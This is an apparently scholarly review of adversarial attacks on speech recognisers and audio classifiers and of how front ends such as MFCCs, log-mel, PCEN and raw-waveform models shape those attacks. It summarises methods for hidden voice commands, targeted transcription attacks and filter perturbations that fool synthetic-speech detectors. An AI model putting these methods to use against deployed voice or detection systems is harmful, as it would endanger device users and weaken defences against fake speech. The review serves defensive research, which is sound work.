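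"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested its attack on 100 recordings, with ten wrong sentences chosen at random as targets for each. Every attempt produced a transcript that matched the target exactly. The average distortion was −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's highest peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. This measure compares peaks, so it is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or an average of a few minutes when ten ran at once.

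They knew the model's weights and fed it the files directly. None of these recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) addressed this by simulating playback during the search, with a band-pass filter, echoes from 615 recorded room responses and random noise inserted ahead of the MFCC step. The gradient passed through those as well. Three short phrases hidden in music then worked on all ten plays, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over the radio. The perturbations were loud, though, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has nearly as much energy as the music.

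The MFCC step may have made single-step attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner found that the single-step gradient sign method could spoil a transcript but could not force a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the MFCC calculation and the many rounds of recurrent processing, but their experiment does not separate the two effects. Attacks that took many small steps could still force a chosen sentence.

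In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, a more traditional recogniser than DeepSpeech, using features made from the logarithm of the magnitude spectrum. They too made the feature step part of the network, according to *Imperio* (2019), a later attack on Kaldi. Attackers no longer have to work out the derivatives by hand. *nnAudio 2* (2026) lists differentiable STFTs in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, alongside convolutional versions like the one Cheuk and colleagues built.

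### Changing the features and rebuilding the sound

An older approach avoids differentiating the front end. The attacker uses the network's gradients to alter the features, then converts the altered features back into sound. Alzantot and colleagues suggested this as a possible white-box attack on MFCC systems, but it has serious drawbacks.

The values in a spectrogram cannot vary independently. At ETSI's settings, one second of sound gives 25,186 spectral values from only 16,000 samples, and neighbouring frames share more than half of their samples. Most altered spectrograms therefore match no sound. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen faced this problem when they attacked music classifiers in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015). After each change, they rebuilt a waveform using the original recording's phase, computed a new spectrogram from it, and continued the attack from that spectrogram.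 The attack cut one genre classifier's accuracy from 49% to chance, with slight but audible perturbations.

MFCCs have the reverse problem. The same second of sound gives only 1,274 coefficients, so many different sounds share them, and the program that rebuilds the audio has to fill in the phase and most of the pitch. Gong and Poellabauer (2018) point out in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* that the listener then hears both the attacker's change and the damage from the conversion, and that the smallest change to the features may not be the smallest change to the sound. Because MFCCs use the logarithm of the energy in each band, a faint noise in a quiet band can shift the features as much as a loud noise in a loud band.

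They measured the damage from converting MFCCs back to audio by rebuilding speech from unaltered MFCCs. The rebuilt speech was as distorted as speech from their own waveform attack at ε = 0.101, with samples scaled to run from 0 to 1. That attack had already reduced every classifier they tested to chance accuracy at ε = 0.08. Ten listeners judged only 6% of the rebuilt clips to be natural speech and identified the speaker's gender correctly 58% of the time, compared with 100% and 98% for clips from the waveform attack at ε = 0.02.

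The rebuilt sound may also lack the features the attacker wanted, because inverting the mel filter bank is only approximate and the recogniser computes its features again from the new waveform. *WaveGuard* (2021) found that a recogniser's mel features for audio rebuilt from a mel spectrogram differed from those for the original audio, and used this to disrupt attacks.

Recent attacks avoid the mismatch by rebuilding the sound as part of the search. They use a neural vocoder, a network that turns features into sound and lets gradients pass through. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, altered the features of a self-supervised speech model, turned them into sound with a vocoder, and measured the loss on a recogniser's output for that sound. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, used the same approach with mel spectrograms to fool a model that rates speech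 quality. Neither attack needed the vocoder to get gradients. Liao and colleagues used one because they expected the results to transfer better and to get past defences built against added noise. On an undefended recogniser, three ordinary waveform attacks were more effective, and the strongest produced a word error rate of 99.5% on English speech, against 75.4% for theirs.

### Hidden gradients as a defence

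The mistake about MFCCs is part of a wider pattern. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. Some included steps with no useful derivative, some changed the input at random, and some used computations so long that the gradient became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

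When a processing step has no useful derivative, attackers run the real step forwards but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many iterations. Carlini and Wagner used the simplest version of this method on MP3 compression. Because the compressed audio closely resembles the original, they computed gradients as if compression changed nothing. Their adversarial recordings still worked after compression, but with about 15 dB more distortion.

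That shortcut would not work for a whole front end, because an MFCC vector does not resemble a waveform. An attacker would instead use a differentiable copy of the MFCC recipe as the approximation. Approximation also matters for systems that compress their features. Phones following ETSI's standard send 4,800 bits for 100 frames each second, which leaves fewer than four bits per coefficient, so the features jump between coarse levels. Those jumps hide the gradient far more effectively than anything in the MFCC recipe itself, but an attacker can also replace them with a smooth approximation.

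Some newer front ends have similar jumps. Speech tokenizers turn sound into discrete codes for a language model, and small changes to the input usually leave a code unchanged. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) targeted the continuous features just before the codes are assigned. They pushed the features of several speech models and the MFCCs away from their original values. The attack made 99.9% of one tokenizer's codes wrong, compared with 56% for random noise of the same energy.

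Taking the raw waveform as input does not guarantee useful gradients either. Gong and Poellabauer attacked a recurrent network that took the waveform as input and produced one output per clip. The gradient shrank as it passed back through the recurrent layers, and it was close to zero for the first 60,000 of a clip's 96,000 samples. They instead computed their perturbations on a similar network without recurrent layers. These perturbations raised the recurrent network's error rate in distinguishing angry and sad speech from 16% to 48%, which is close to chance. DeepSpeech is also recurrent, but it produces an output for every frame, which probably explains why Carlini and Wagner could attack whole recordings.

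Athalye and colleagues list signs that hidden gradients have affected an evaluation. One sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. A test of Alzantot's keyword recogniser with gradients that stopped at the MFCCs would have shown this pattern. So when a study reports that an MFCC system resisted a white-box attack, the first thing to check is whether the gradient reached the waveform.

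### What the attacker still has to pay for

An attacker can compute gradients more easily and exactly for an end-to-end model, because the software that trained it can differentiate the deployed system's own calculation with respect to the waveform. With a separate front end, the attacker has to write or find a differentiable copy and match its window, number of bands, logarithm and padding to the original. In a white-box attack, this takes a modest amount of programming.

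Small differences in framing can still make an attack fail. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples of silence, a twentieth of a second, to the start of adversarial recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples. Shifts of 320 or 640 samples left the frames unchanged, while other shifts changed the features and moved the transcript up to 30 character edits from the target. A recogniser listening through a microphone starts at an unpredictable moment, and moving the loudspeaker by about 2 cm shifts the sound by one sample. Dörr and colleagues made their perturbations more tolerant of shifts by randomly shifting the recording during the search. Attacks on learned front ends may also be sensitive to shifts, since wav2vec 2.0 also produces an output every 320 samples.

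In a black-box attack, the feature settings are one more thing the attacker doesn't know. The attacker might build a substitute with 80 mel bands when the real system has 23, and the perturbation may then not transfer. Attacks that rely on confidence scores don't need the settings, because they treat the front end and back end as a single function. But they require more queries and are limited to more modest targets. Yakura and Sakuma noted that the black-box attack then available against DeepSpeech could force phrases of at most two words. An attacker who lacked the back end's weights would face much the same limits if the model took raw waveforms.

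## What does each front end ignore, and can an attacker use it?

A recogniser can disagree with a listener in two ways, and an attacker can use either. It may react to a change that people can't hear, and transcribe a clip that sounds like "yes" as "no". Most of the attacks described so far work this way. It may also give the same answer for two sounds that people hear as completely different, so a command can still work after the attacker has distorted it so badly that nobody in the room recognises it as speech. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe networks with the first failure as too sensitive and networks with the second as too invariant.

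The front end affects both failures because the back end receives only its output. When two inputs produce the same values at one stage of a feedforward network, no later stage can distinguish them, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A perturbation that leaves the features unchanged therefore cannot change the system's output. But the system will also accept any sound whose features match those of a command, however strange it sounds.

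Training a classifier to resist small perturbations can make it more likely to miss meaningful changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that image classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their answer when the true answer had changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same effect even in classifiers trained to resist only very small perturbations.

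### Different sounds with the same MFCCs

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, write the MFCC calculation for one frame x in a single line:

$$\text{MFCC}(x) = C \log\left(B\,\lVert Ax \rVert^2\right)$$

A is the Fourier transform, B is the mel filter bank, and C is the final cosine transform. The squared magnitude applies separately at each frequency.

The squaring discards phase, so turning a waveform upside down leaves its MFCCs unchanged, and people can't hear the difference either. Reversing the samples of a single frame before windowing also leaves its power spectrum unchanged, because the Hamming window is symmetrical. At ETSI's settings, B turns 257 powers into 23 sums, so there are at least 234 independent ways to shift energy between frequencies without changing any of the sums. C turns 23 log energies into 13 coefficients, which adds ten independent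 ways to change the log energies without changing the coefficients.

Neighbouring frames share samples, so an attacker can't choose each frame's phase freely, and losing the phase leaves much less room than it would in an isolated frame. Most of the room comes from the mel filter bank. For the whole calculation, the derivative of the MFCCs with respect to the waveform is a table of 1,274 rows and 16,000 columns. There must be at least 16,000 − 1,274 = 14,726 independent directions in which a small change to the waveform has no effect on the MFCCs, to a first approximation. The same count for other front ends gives:

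| Front end | Numbers for one second | Directions that must have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, 13 per frame | 1,274 | 14,726 |
| Log-mel, 23 bands | 2,254 | 13,746 |
| Log-mel, 80 bands | 7,840 | 8,160 |
| Log-mel, 128 bands | 12,544 | 3,456 |
| Input layers of wav2vec 2.0 | About 25,000 | 0 |
| First layer of SincNet | About 1.26 million | 0 |

A zero in the last column means only that the count alone doesn't force the front end to discard information. The front end may still do so. SincNet's filters, for example, may leave gaps between their bands, and sound in a gap would barely affect the output. The later layers of any recogniser must also discard a lot, since thousands of different recordings of "stop" must all produce the same word.

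The count also doesn't show which changes people would notice. Many of the discarded details matter little to listeners, as the designers of the mel scale intended, but others are obvious. If hiss replaces the buzz of the vocal folds and the broad shape of the spectrum stays the same, the MFCCs change little, but a normal voice becomes a whisper. People can still understand a whisper, so this change doesn't hide a command. To do that, the attacker needs a sound that has the same features as the command but that people can't understand.

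### Commands that sound like noise

Vaidya and colleagues' initial findings in *Cocaine Noodles* suggested that a machine can recognise speech in audio that people hear as noise. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack with more careful tests. They computed the MFCCs of a spoken command and rebuilt a sound from them with added noise, which removes much of the information that listeners need but a recogniser doesn't. They adjusted the settings by trial and error until they could no longer understand the command but a phone still accepted it. They then played the commands to two phones running Google's recogniser, with background noise 15 dB quieter than the commands, and paid online workers to transcribe the same commands.

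| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" but failed for "Call 911", which people understood better than the phones did. Carlini and colleagues had believed this clip was unintelligible. They suggest that the phrase may be so familiar in the US that listeners expect it.

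Their second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that takes MFCCs. They first tried to exploit the many-to-one mapping directly. For each new frame, they searched for 160 samples that would produce the 13 target coefficients. Although many sets of samples could produce the same coefficients, the results were no better than the phone attack's.

Carlini and colleagues made their commands unintelligible to people through two changes that exploited the back end. They accepted any sequence of MFCCs that Sphinx would match to the right speech sounds, instead of aiming for a particular one. They also gave each speech sound about four frames, where normal speech might use a dozen, because Sphinx is much less sensitive to duration than people are. Of 377 transcriptions by listeners, one had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. One such command took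 32 hours to generate, and Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away. So the MFCCs allowed a hidden command, but much of the invariance that made it unintelligible was in the back end.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, wanted an attack that needed no knowledge of the back end. They distorted recordings in four ways: reversing short stretches of the waveform, randomising the phase, adding tones above the range that recognisers keep, and speeding up the speech. They tested twelve speech and speaker recognisers, seven of them proprietary. For every system and test phrase, they found at least one distorted version that the system still recognised correctly. They then played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker to seven of the speech recognisers. DeepSpeech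 transcribed all 15 of its clips correctly, and the other six systems transcribed 20 of 24.

The weak point is the claim that people would hear only noise. Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test, calling a small study "redundant and prone to error", and relied on general findings about hearing. Their most effective distortion was reversing short stretches of speech, which listeners can understand well when the stretches are short enough. In *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2*, native speakers identified 97% of words with 10 ms stretches reversed and 95% with 30 ms, but only 24% with 90 ms. *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech* also reports that listeners can repeat sentences correctly when the stretches last 20 or 40 ms.

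The attack reversed shorter stretches, 1 to 3.4 ms long in the most distorted clips. Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2017), in *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform*, found speech fully intelligible when the stretches contained only a few samples, so the attack's range lies between two ranges in which people understand speech well. People may do worse there because reversal affects the spectrum differently. Reversing stretches of length T spreads a steady tone over other frequencies, most of them within 1/T of the original. For 20 ms stretches, 1/T is 50 Hz, which hardly disturbs a vowel. For 1 ms stretches, it is 1,000 Hz, and reversal moves about 80% of a 750 Hz tone's energy to 250 and 1,250 Hz.

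A shift that large also changes the mel energies, which undermines Abdullah and colleagues' explanation. They say that the features of the distorted and original speech are virtually identical because the Fourier transform is a many-to-one function. But the transform is reversible, and the information is lost when the front end takes the magnitude. With stretches of 1 ms, the magnitudes change too, so the recognisers must have tolerated altered features. Randomising the phase exploits the lost information more directly, but it worked less well than reversal. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to not knowing the systems' Fourier settings, which matter when frames overlap.

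### Were any raw-waveform systems tested?

Neither study of hidden commands tested a system known to take the raw waveform. One tested Sphinx, which uses MFCCs, and Google's system, whose front end was undisclosed. Of the twelve systems Abdullah and colleagues tested in the other, four used MFCCs, one used mel-spectral features, and seven had unknown front ends. One of the four was Mozilla DeepSpeech, which they list as "end-to-end" and cite as evidence that the attack works without predefined signal processing, although Carlini and Wagner's attack had already shown that it took MFCCs.

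The closest substitute is an experiment on distorted speech without an attacker. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) compared wav2vec 2.0, which takes the waveform, with DeepSpeech and two recognisers that use spectrograms. When short stretches of speech were reversed, all four systems followed roughly the same pattern as people. When the samples within each stretch were shuffled, all four failed at around 2 ms. wav2vec 2.0 had access to the phase but did not depend on it, so the reversal attack would probably work on wav2vec 2.0 as well. Because the systems matched people closely, there is also reason to doubt that reversal alone hides a command from people.

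The systems differed more when silence or noise replaced parts of the speech. The results for wav2vec 2.0 were closest to those of human listeners, but it also differed from the other systems in its architecture and pre-training, so the front end may not be the reason. People struggle with speech played much too fast, but recover when short silences between the pieces restore its original length. All four recognisers failed on this kind of speech, and got worse as the silences grew.

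Feather and colleagues looked for the layer at which a network's invariances stop matching a listener's. They built two word recognisers with a fixed front end modelled on the inner ear, followed by learned layers. They adjusted noise until it produced almost the same values at a chosen layer as a recording of speech, and twenty listeners tried to identify the word. The listeners did much worse when the match was at a late layer, where the sounds resembled noise, although the network still gave the original word. The learned layers had added invariances that people don't share, which shows that a learned stage can make hidden commands possible. The result doesn't show that MFCCs are safe, because they discard more than a detailed model of the inner ear does.

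Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, generally made these sounds easier for people to recognise. It helped more when Feather and colleagues attacked the front end's output during training than when they attacked the waveform. This does not necessarily contradict Jacobsen's result for images, because the two experiments measured different things. Jacobsen looked for changes near a given image that altered its true label, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and could end up far from the original recording. Among the adversarially trained audio models, those that best resisted small perturbations did not clearly produce the most recognisable sounds.

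### A SincNet model and the top of the spectrum

SincNet keeps much more of the waveform than MFCCs do, which leaves more for an attacker to work with. In *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked the published SincNet speaker model on TIMIT recordings of 462 speakers. They trained a small network to produce a perturbation for any recording in one pass, without computing new gradients. They used a second network, which recognises speech sounds, to discourage changes that would alter the words. The attack raised the share of misidentified sentences from 1.52% to 99.2%. When they tried to make the model name a particular speaker, it did so 72.1% of the time, averaged over five targets.

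They report an SNR of 57.2 dB, but the formula they print is not the standard one:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left[\left(\sigma_s^2 / \sigma_e^2\right)\right]^2$$

They define σ_s² and σ_e² as the mean squares of the speech and the perturbation, so the outer square is an extra one that doubles the result in decibels. If they calculated the SNR this way, the standard value is 28.6 dB. For speech with an average amplitude of 3,000, the perturbation would then average about 110 instead of 4. The extra square could be a misprint, but the training settings suggest that they did use it in the calculation. Their loudness penalty did not apply to changes smaller than 0.01, which is about 330 in 16-bit units if samples run from −1 to 1, so little in the training would have pushed the perturbation down to 4.

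The perturbation covered the whole spectrum but was strongest between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. Li and colleagues conclude that this band strongly affects speaker recognition. They also cite a score of 4.2 out of 4.5 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, as evidence that people would not notice the change. The version of PESQ they cite is for narrow-band telephone speech, which stops well below 7,000 Hz, so the score is weak evidence that people would not notice the strongest part of the perturbation.

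A mel filter bank would probably weaken this perturbation, though Li and colleagues did not test one. The highest of ETSI's 23 filters covers about 6,400 to 8,000 Hz, and the one below it ends near 7,160 Hz. A perturbation between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz can spread over 32 Fourier frequencies, but nearly all of its effect would be on one number per frame. With 80 mel bands, it would affect about four. The filters would remove the perturbation's fine pattern, but the attacker could still change a band's total energy, and the logarithm can amplify that change when the band is quiet.

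A front end that ignores everything above 4,000 Hz would remove that part of the perturbation completely. It would also remove much of the sound of consonants such as "s", and perhaps some clues to who is speaking. An attacker who knew about the limit could train a new perturbation for the remaining frequencies, where the original perturbation already had energy. The original's strength at 7,000 to 8,000 Hz may show where this model was easiest to attack, but it doesn't show that the model was safe at other frequencies.

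### Filters and mean normalisation

Microphones, telephone lines and rooms all change the balance of frequencies in a recording, and people mostly ignore this. Many speech systems have a step that ignores it too. Suppose a fixed filter with frequency response G[k] changes the sound. If the filter's response to a click is short compared with a frame, each Fourier value is multiplied by about G[k]. If the gain is also nearly constant across each mel band, then

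$$E'_m \approx |G_m|^2 E_m, \qquad L'_m \approx L_m + \ln |G_m|^2$$

where G_m is the gain in band m. The filter adds a constant to each log energy, the same in every frame. The cosine transform is a weighted sum, so each MFCC shifts by a constant as well. Subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording removes the constant. This is cepstral mean normalisation. The same subtraction works for log-mel features, band by band. Sphinx subtracts a running average so that it can work on live speech.

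Halving the amplitude in one band lowers its log energy by 1.39 in every frame and lowers the average by the same amount, so the normalised feature doesn't change.

The cancellation is less accurate when the approximation is poor. A long echo carries energy from one frame into the next. A narrow notch inside a wide upper band removes much more energy from frames where the sound falls in the notch than from others. There is no constant to subtract when the filter changes over time, or when a band is so quiet that noise or the floor on the logarithm sets its value. Short recordings are a problem even without an attacker, because their average reflects what the person said as well as the microphone.

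Raw-waveform models don't get this protection automatically. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) used filters to attack raw-waveform detectors of synthetic speech. They optimised one filter for each speech generator to make its output pass as genuine, using half of the generator's recordings, and tested it on the other half. They fixed the filter's middle weight at 1, which kept the result close to the original speech. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for three detectors, each tested against filters made for it. RawNet2 and AASIST used sinc filters, and the third detector used a version of wav2vec 2.0.

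| Filter weights | Duration | RawNet2 | AASIST | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 3.29 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 65 | 4 ms | 15.59 | 5.54 | 8.33 |
| 513 | 32 ms | 21.95 | 13.87 | 6.98 |
| 1,025 | 64 ms | 21.91 | 12.71 | 12.30 |
| 4,097 | 256 ms | 11.92 | 6.62 | 11.15 |

The filters need few weights and work on recordings they were not optimised for, so an attacker can apply them in real time. Longer filters added audible reverberation. Panariello and colleagues also tested a 257-weight filter against each detector combined with a speaker-verification system, so the fake voice had to fool both. The equal error rate rose from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with wav2vec 2.0. They suggest that fooling wav2vec 2.0, the larger model, takes so much distortion that the voice no longer resembles its target. The wav2vec 2.0 detector had also been trained on far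 more speech than the others, so its front end may not be the only reason it held up better.

Panariello and colleagues did not attack a detector that uses mean normalisation. A 4 ms filter is short enough for normalisation to cancel reasonably well, at least where the filter's gain varies little within a band. Filters of 32 ms or more are longer than a frame, so much of their effect would probably survive. Normalisation would also remove some of the detector's evidence. One of the filters made for RawNet2 cut frequencies around 450, 900, 1,300, 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, presumably where RawNet2 found traces of that speech generator. If a generator always leaves too much energy at 450 Hz, subtracting the average spectrum removes most of that clue even without an attack.

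Mel features without normalisation are also vulnerable to filters. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, attacked two classifiers that take mel spectrograms, one with 128 bands and one with 64. Their attack multiplies each band by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε that is fixed throughout the clip, like the sliders on an equaliser. It chooses at most 128 values, whereas an ordinary attack can change every sample. Accuracy still fell sharply on environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments, even at small ε. Training on clips with random changes in volume and missing blocks of frequency did not protect the classifiers. Multipliers found with gradients did significantly more damage than those found by random search in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

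In principle, mean normalisation defeats this attack completely. If the multipliers act on the energies before the logarithm, as a physical filter would, each one adds a constant to its band's log energy. Subtracting the band's average over time removes that constant exactly, without approximating the filter's length or the band's width. Dettmer and colleagues did not test mean normalisation, and it would be a poor choice for some of their sounds, because the average spectrum is much of what distinguishes a vacuum cleaner from an engine, or a flute from a violin. The loss should be smaller for spoken commands, because changes over time carry most of their meaning.

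They instead used adversarial training, which keeps the average spectrum. One of the two classifiers became much more resistant to attack on all three kinds of sound, but it was slightly less accurate on unaltered clips and took up to ten times as long to train. Its accuracy still fell when the attack used a larger ε than the training had.

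## How much can each front end amplify a small change?

A front end can erase a change to the waveform, or it can pass the change on to the back end larger than it arrived. The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. For a front end φ, it is the smallest number K_φ for which

$$\lVert \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x) \rVert \le K_\varphi \lVert \delta \rVert$$

for every sound x and every perturbation δ, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If K_φ is 3, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the features by at most 0.3.

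The back end has its own constant, K_b. The front end can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of at most K_φ, and the back end can enlarge the result by a factor of at most K_b, so the whole system can enlarge the perturbation by a factor of at most K_φ × K_b. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) proves a version of this bound in which every layer contributes a factor.

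Such a bound can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the answer. Suppose the correct word beats its closest rival by a score of 6, K_φ is 3, and K_b, measured on that gap, is 20. Then no perturbation smaller than 6/60 = 0.1 can close the gap. If samples run from −1 to 1, a second of speech with an average amplitude of 3,000 in 16-bit units has a size of about 11.6, so the guarantee covers every perturbation with an SNR above about 41 dB.

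The real margin may be much larger, because the product assumes that the worst cases coincide. The front end might amplify hiss at 8,000 Hz most, while the back end barely uses that band. The constants also cover every possible sound, including some that no recording contains. Even the bound for a single network can be loose. Balan and colleagues analyzed a three-layer network of fixed wavelet filters with 40 outputs. When they bounded each output separately and added the results, they found that the squared change could grow by a factor of up to 40. When they treated each layer's filters together, accounting for how the filters share a perturbation's limited energy, the factor fell to 1, which is the exact value.

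A front end's constant K_φ also means little on its own, because it depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all the features by ten divides K_φ by ten, but a back end trained on the smaller features can cancel that reduction with weights ten times as large.

### Filter banks and frame bounds

A filter bank is linear, so its output changes by exactly what it would produce if the perturbation were played alone. Its frame bounds A and B are the smallest and largest factors by which it can scale a signal's energy:

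$$A\lVert x\rVert^2 \le \lVert \Phi x\rVert^2 \le B\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The Lipschitz constant is √B, where B is the upper bound. *Hold Me Tight* (Haider, Perfler and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bounds are easy to compute when the filters produce an output for every input sample. The lower bound, A, is then the lowest sum of all the filters' squared gains at any frequency, and B is the highest.

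If A is zero, some sounds vanish. Hidden commands can exploit this blind spot, but it doesn't help an attacker amplify a perturbation. Balan and colleagues leave A out of their analysis because a classifier has to discard some information anyway.

Many papers report the condition number κ = B/A, which doesn't depend on units. A bank with κ = 1 is "tight", meaning it scales the energy of every sound equally. *Hold Me Tight* gives κ = 2 for an STFT with a Hann window, which tapers to zero at both ends, and frames that start half a window apart. A sample at the centre of one frame has a weight of 1 there and 0 in the next, so its squared weights add up to 1, while a sample midway between two centres has a weight of ½ in each, so its squared weights add up to ½. The ratio of these totals is κ. ETSI's frames overlap more, and the same calculation gives a κ of about 1.1 away from the ends of the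 clip.

The filter that ETSI applies before the STFT is far from tight. It subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which multiplies the amplitude by 0.03 at 0 Hz and by 1.97 at 8,000 Hz, so its condition number κ is about 4,300. But the filter boosts speech at high frequencies as much as it boosts the perturbation, and after the logarithm, a fixed gain in a band only adds a constant. A high condition number in one stage can therefore be harmless once the next stage is applied.

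### The logarithm in a quiet band

The logarithm can amplify a change far more than the filters do. Software often computes L = ln(E + ε), where E is a band's energy and ε is now a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, not the size of an attack. The slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dE} = \frac{1}{E+\varepsilon}$$

The same added energy therefore changes L much more in a quiet band than in a loud one. The table shows the change in L when a perturbation adds 0.001 to a band's energy.

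| Energy before | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.087 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With no ε, the quietest band changes almost 700 times as much as the loudest. An attacker therefore has a reason to add energy in bands where the speech has little, especially if a loud neighbouring band keeps people from hearing the added sound.

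Attackers change amplitudes, and the squaring step comes between amplitude and energy. Squaring alone has no finite Lipschitz constant, since changing an amplitude a by d changes its square by 2ad + d², which grows with a. Balan and colleagues get a finite constant for squared outputs only by limiting how large the input can be. The logarithm removes this problem for loud sounds and creates one for quiet ones. If E = a², the slope of L with respect to a is

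$$\frac{2a}{a^2+\varepsilon}$$

which peaks at 1/√ε when a = √ε. An ε of 0.01 limits the slope to 10, and an ε of one millionth limits it to 1,000. With no ε and no floor, the slope has no limit, and the front end has no finite Lipschitz constant. ETSI's floor of −50 on the log energy does give a finite one, but the slope with respect to a band's value can still reach e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is useless as a guarantee.

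A defender can choose a larger ε, but this reduces detail in quiet sounds. With ε = 0.01, the back end receives almost the same value for energies of 0.001 and 0.002, whether an attacker or a faint consonant caused the difference. Background noise in a room has a similar effect.

### PCEN and recent loudness

PCEN divides a channel's energy by a running average, so the channel's sensitivity depends mainly on how loud it has been recently. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-End for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (Meng, Sethu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual starting values, α = 0.96, s = 0.04, δ = 2 and r = 0.5. The next table uses these values, with a negligible ε, to compare how much the logarithm and PCEN outputs change when a perturbation raises the energy from 0.001 to 0.002.

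| Situation | Logarithm | PCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Channel long quiet, first frame of the perturbation | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Channel long quiet, perturbation continues for a second or more | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| Channel long at energy 1, dips to 0.001 for one frame | 0.69 | 0.0004 |

PCEN and the logarithm have different output scales. PCEN's output is 0.25 for a channel that stays at 0.001 and 0.32 for one that stays at 1, so a jump of 0.20 is large for PCEN. PCEN almost cancels a steady perturbation and protects brief dips in loud speech, but a sudden noise after a long quiet stretch still has a large effect. If the channel has been silent, only ε limits the slope, as with the logarithm.

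The running average also lets a perturbation affect later frames. Suppose the energy in a channel jumps from 0.001 to 0.01 for one frame. In the next frame, the energy is back to normal, but PCEN's output is 0.19 instead of 0.25. The burst's contribution to the average takes 17 frames, or 170 ms, to halve. An attacker could weaken the start of a sound in PCEN's output by placing noise just before it, although none of the studies described here tested that.

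Meng and colleagues built a version of LEAF in which a small recurrent network resets two PCEN parameters as the sound changes. Trained and tested on clips with background speech, music and sudden changes in loudness, it recognised 55.75% of everyday sounds, compared with 38.5% to 40% for three versions of LEAF without the network. None of these disturbances came from an attacker. Amplification may be harder to bound in this design because it uses a simplified formula that raises the energy to a power between 0.2 and 1 and drops the offset δ. For powers below 0.5, the slope with respect to amplitude grows without limit as the energy approaches zero. Any bound would also have to cover the recurrent network, because a perturbation can change the parameters as well as the energies.

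### The cosine transform

The last stage of the MFCC recipe can't amplify a small change if its cosine transform is orthonormal. Such a transform rotates the list of log energies without changing the distance between any two lists, and dropping coefficients can't increase it. ETSI's formula isn't orthonormal. It multiplies the component behind c₀ by √23, or about 4.8, and the others by about 3.4, but the back end's weights can compensate for these fixed changes of scale.

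Keeping only 13 of 23 coefficients discards part of an attacker's change. If the transform is orthonormal, a change to a single band retains 13/23 of its squared size, or about 57%, when averaged over all bands. An attacker who knows how the features are computed can avoid this loss by changing neighbouring bands together, so that the change varies smoothly across the spectrum and falls within the coefficients that are kept.

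### Small stretches in time

Some changes that a listener barely notices have a large ‖δ‖. Playing a clip 1% slower, for example, shifts its later samples so far that the difference between the two versions has more energy than the original speech. The SNR is about −3 dB, and a bound based on ‖δ‖ doesn't help. In *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, Andén and Mallat (2013) instead measure these time-warps by the amount of stretching. They call a representation stable if the change in its output, relative to the size of the signal, is at most a constant times that amount.

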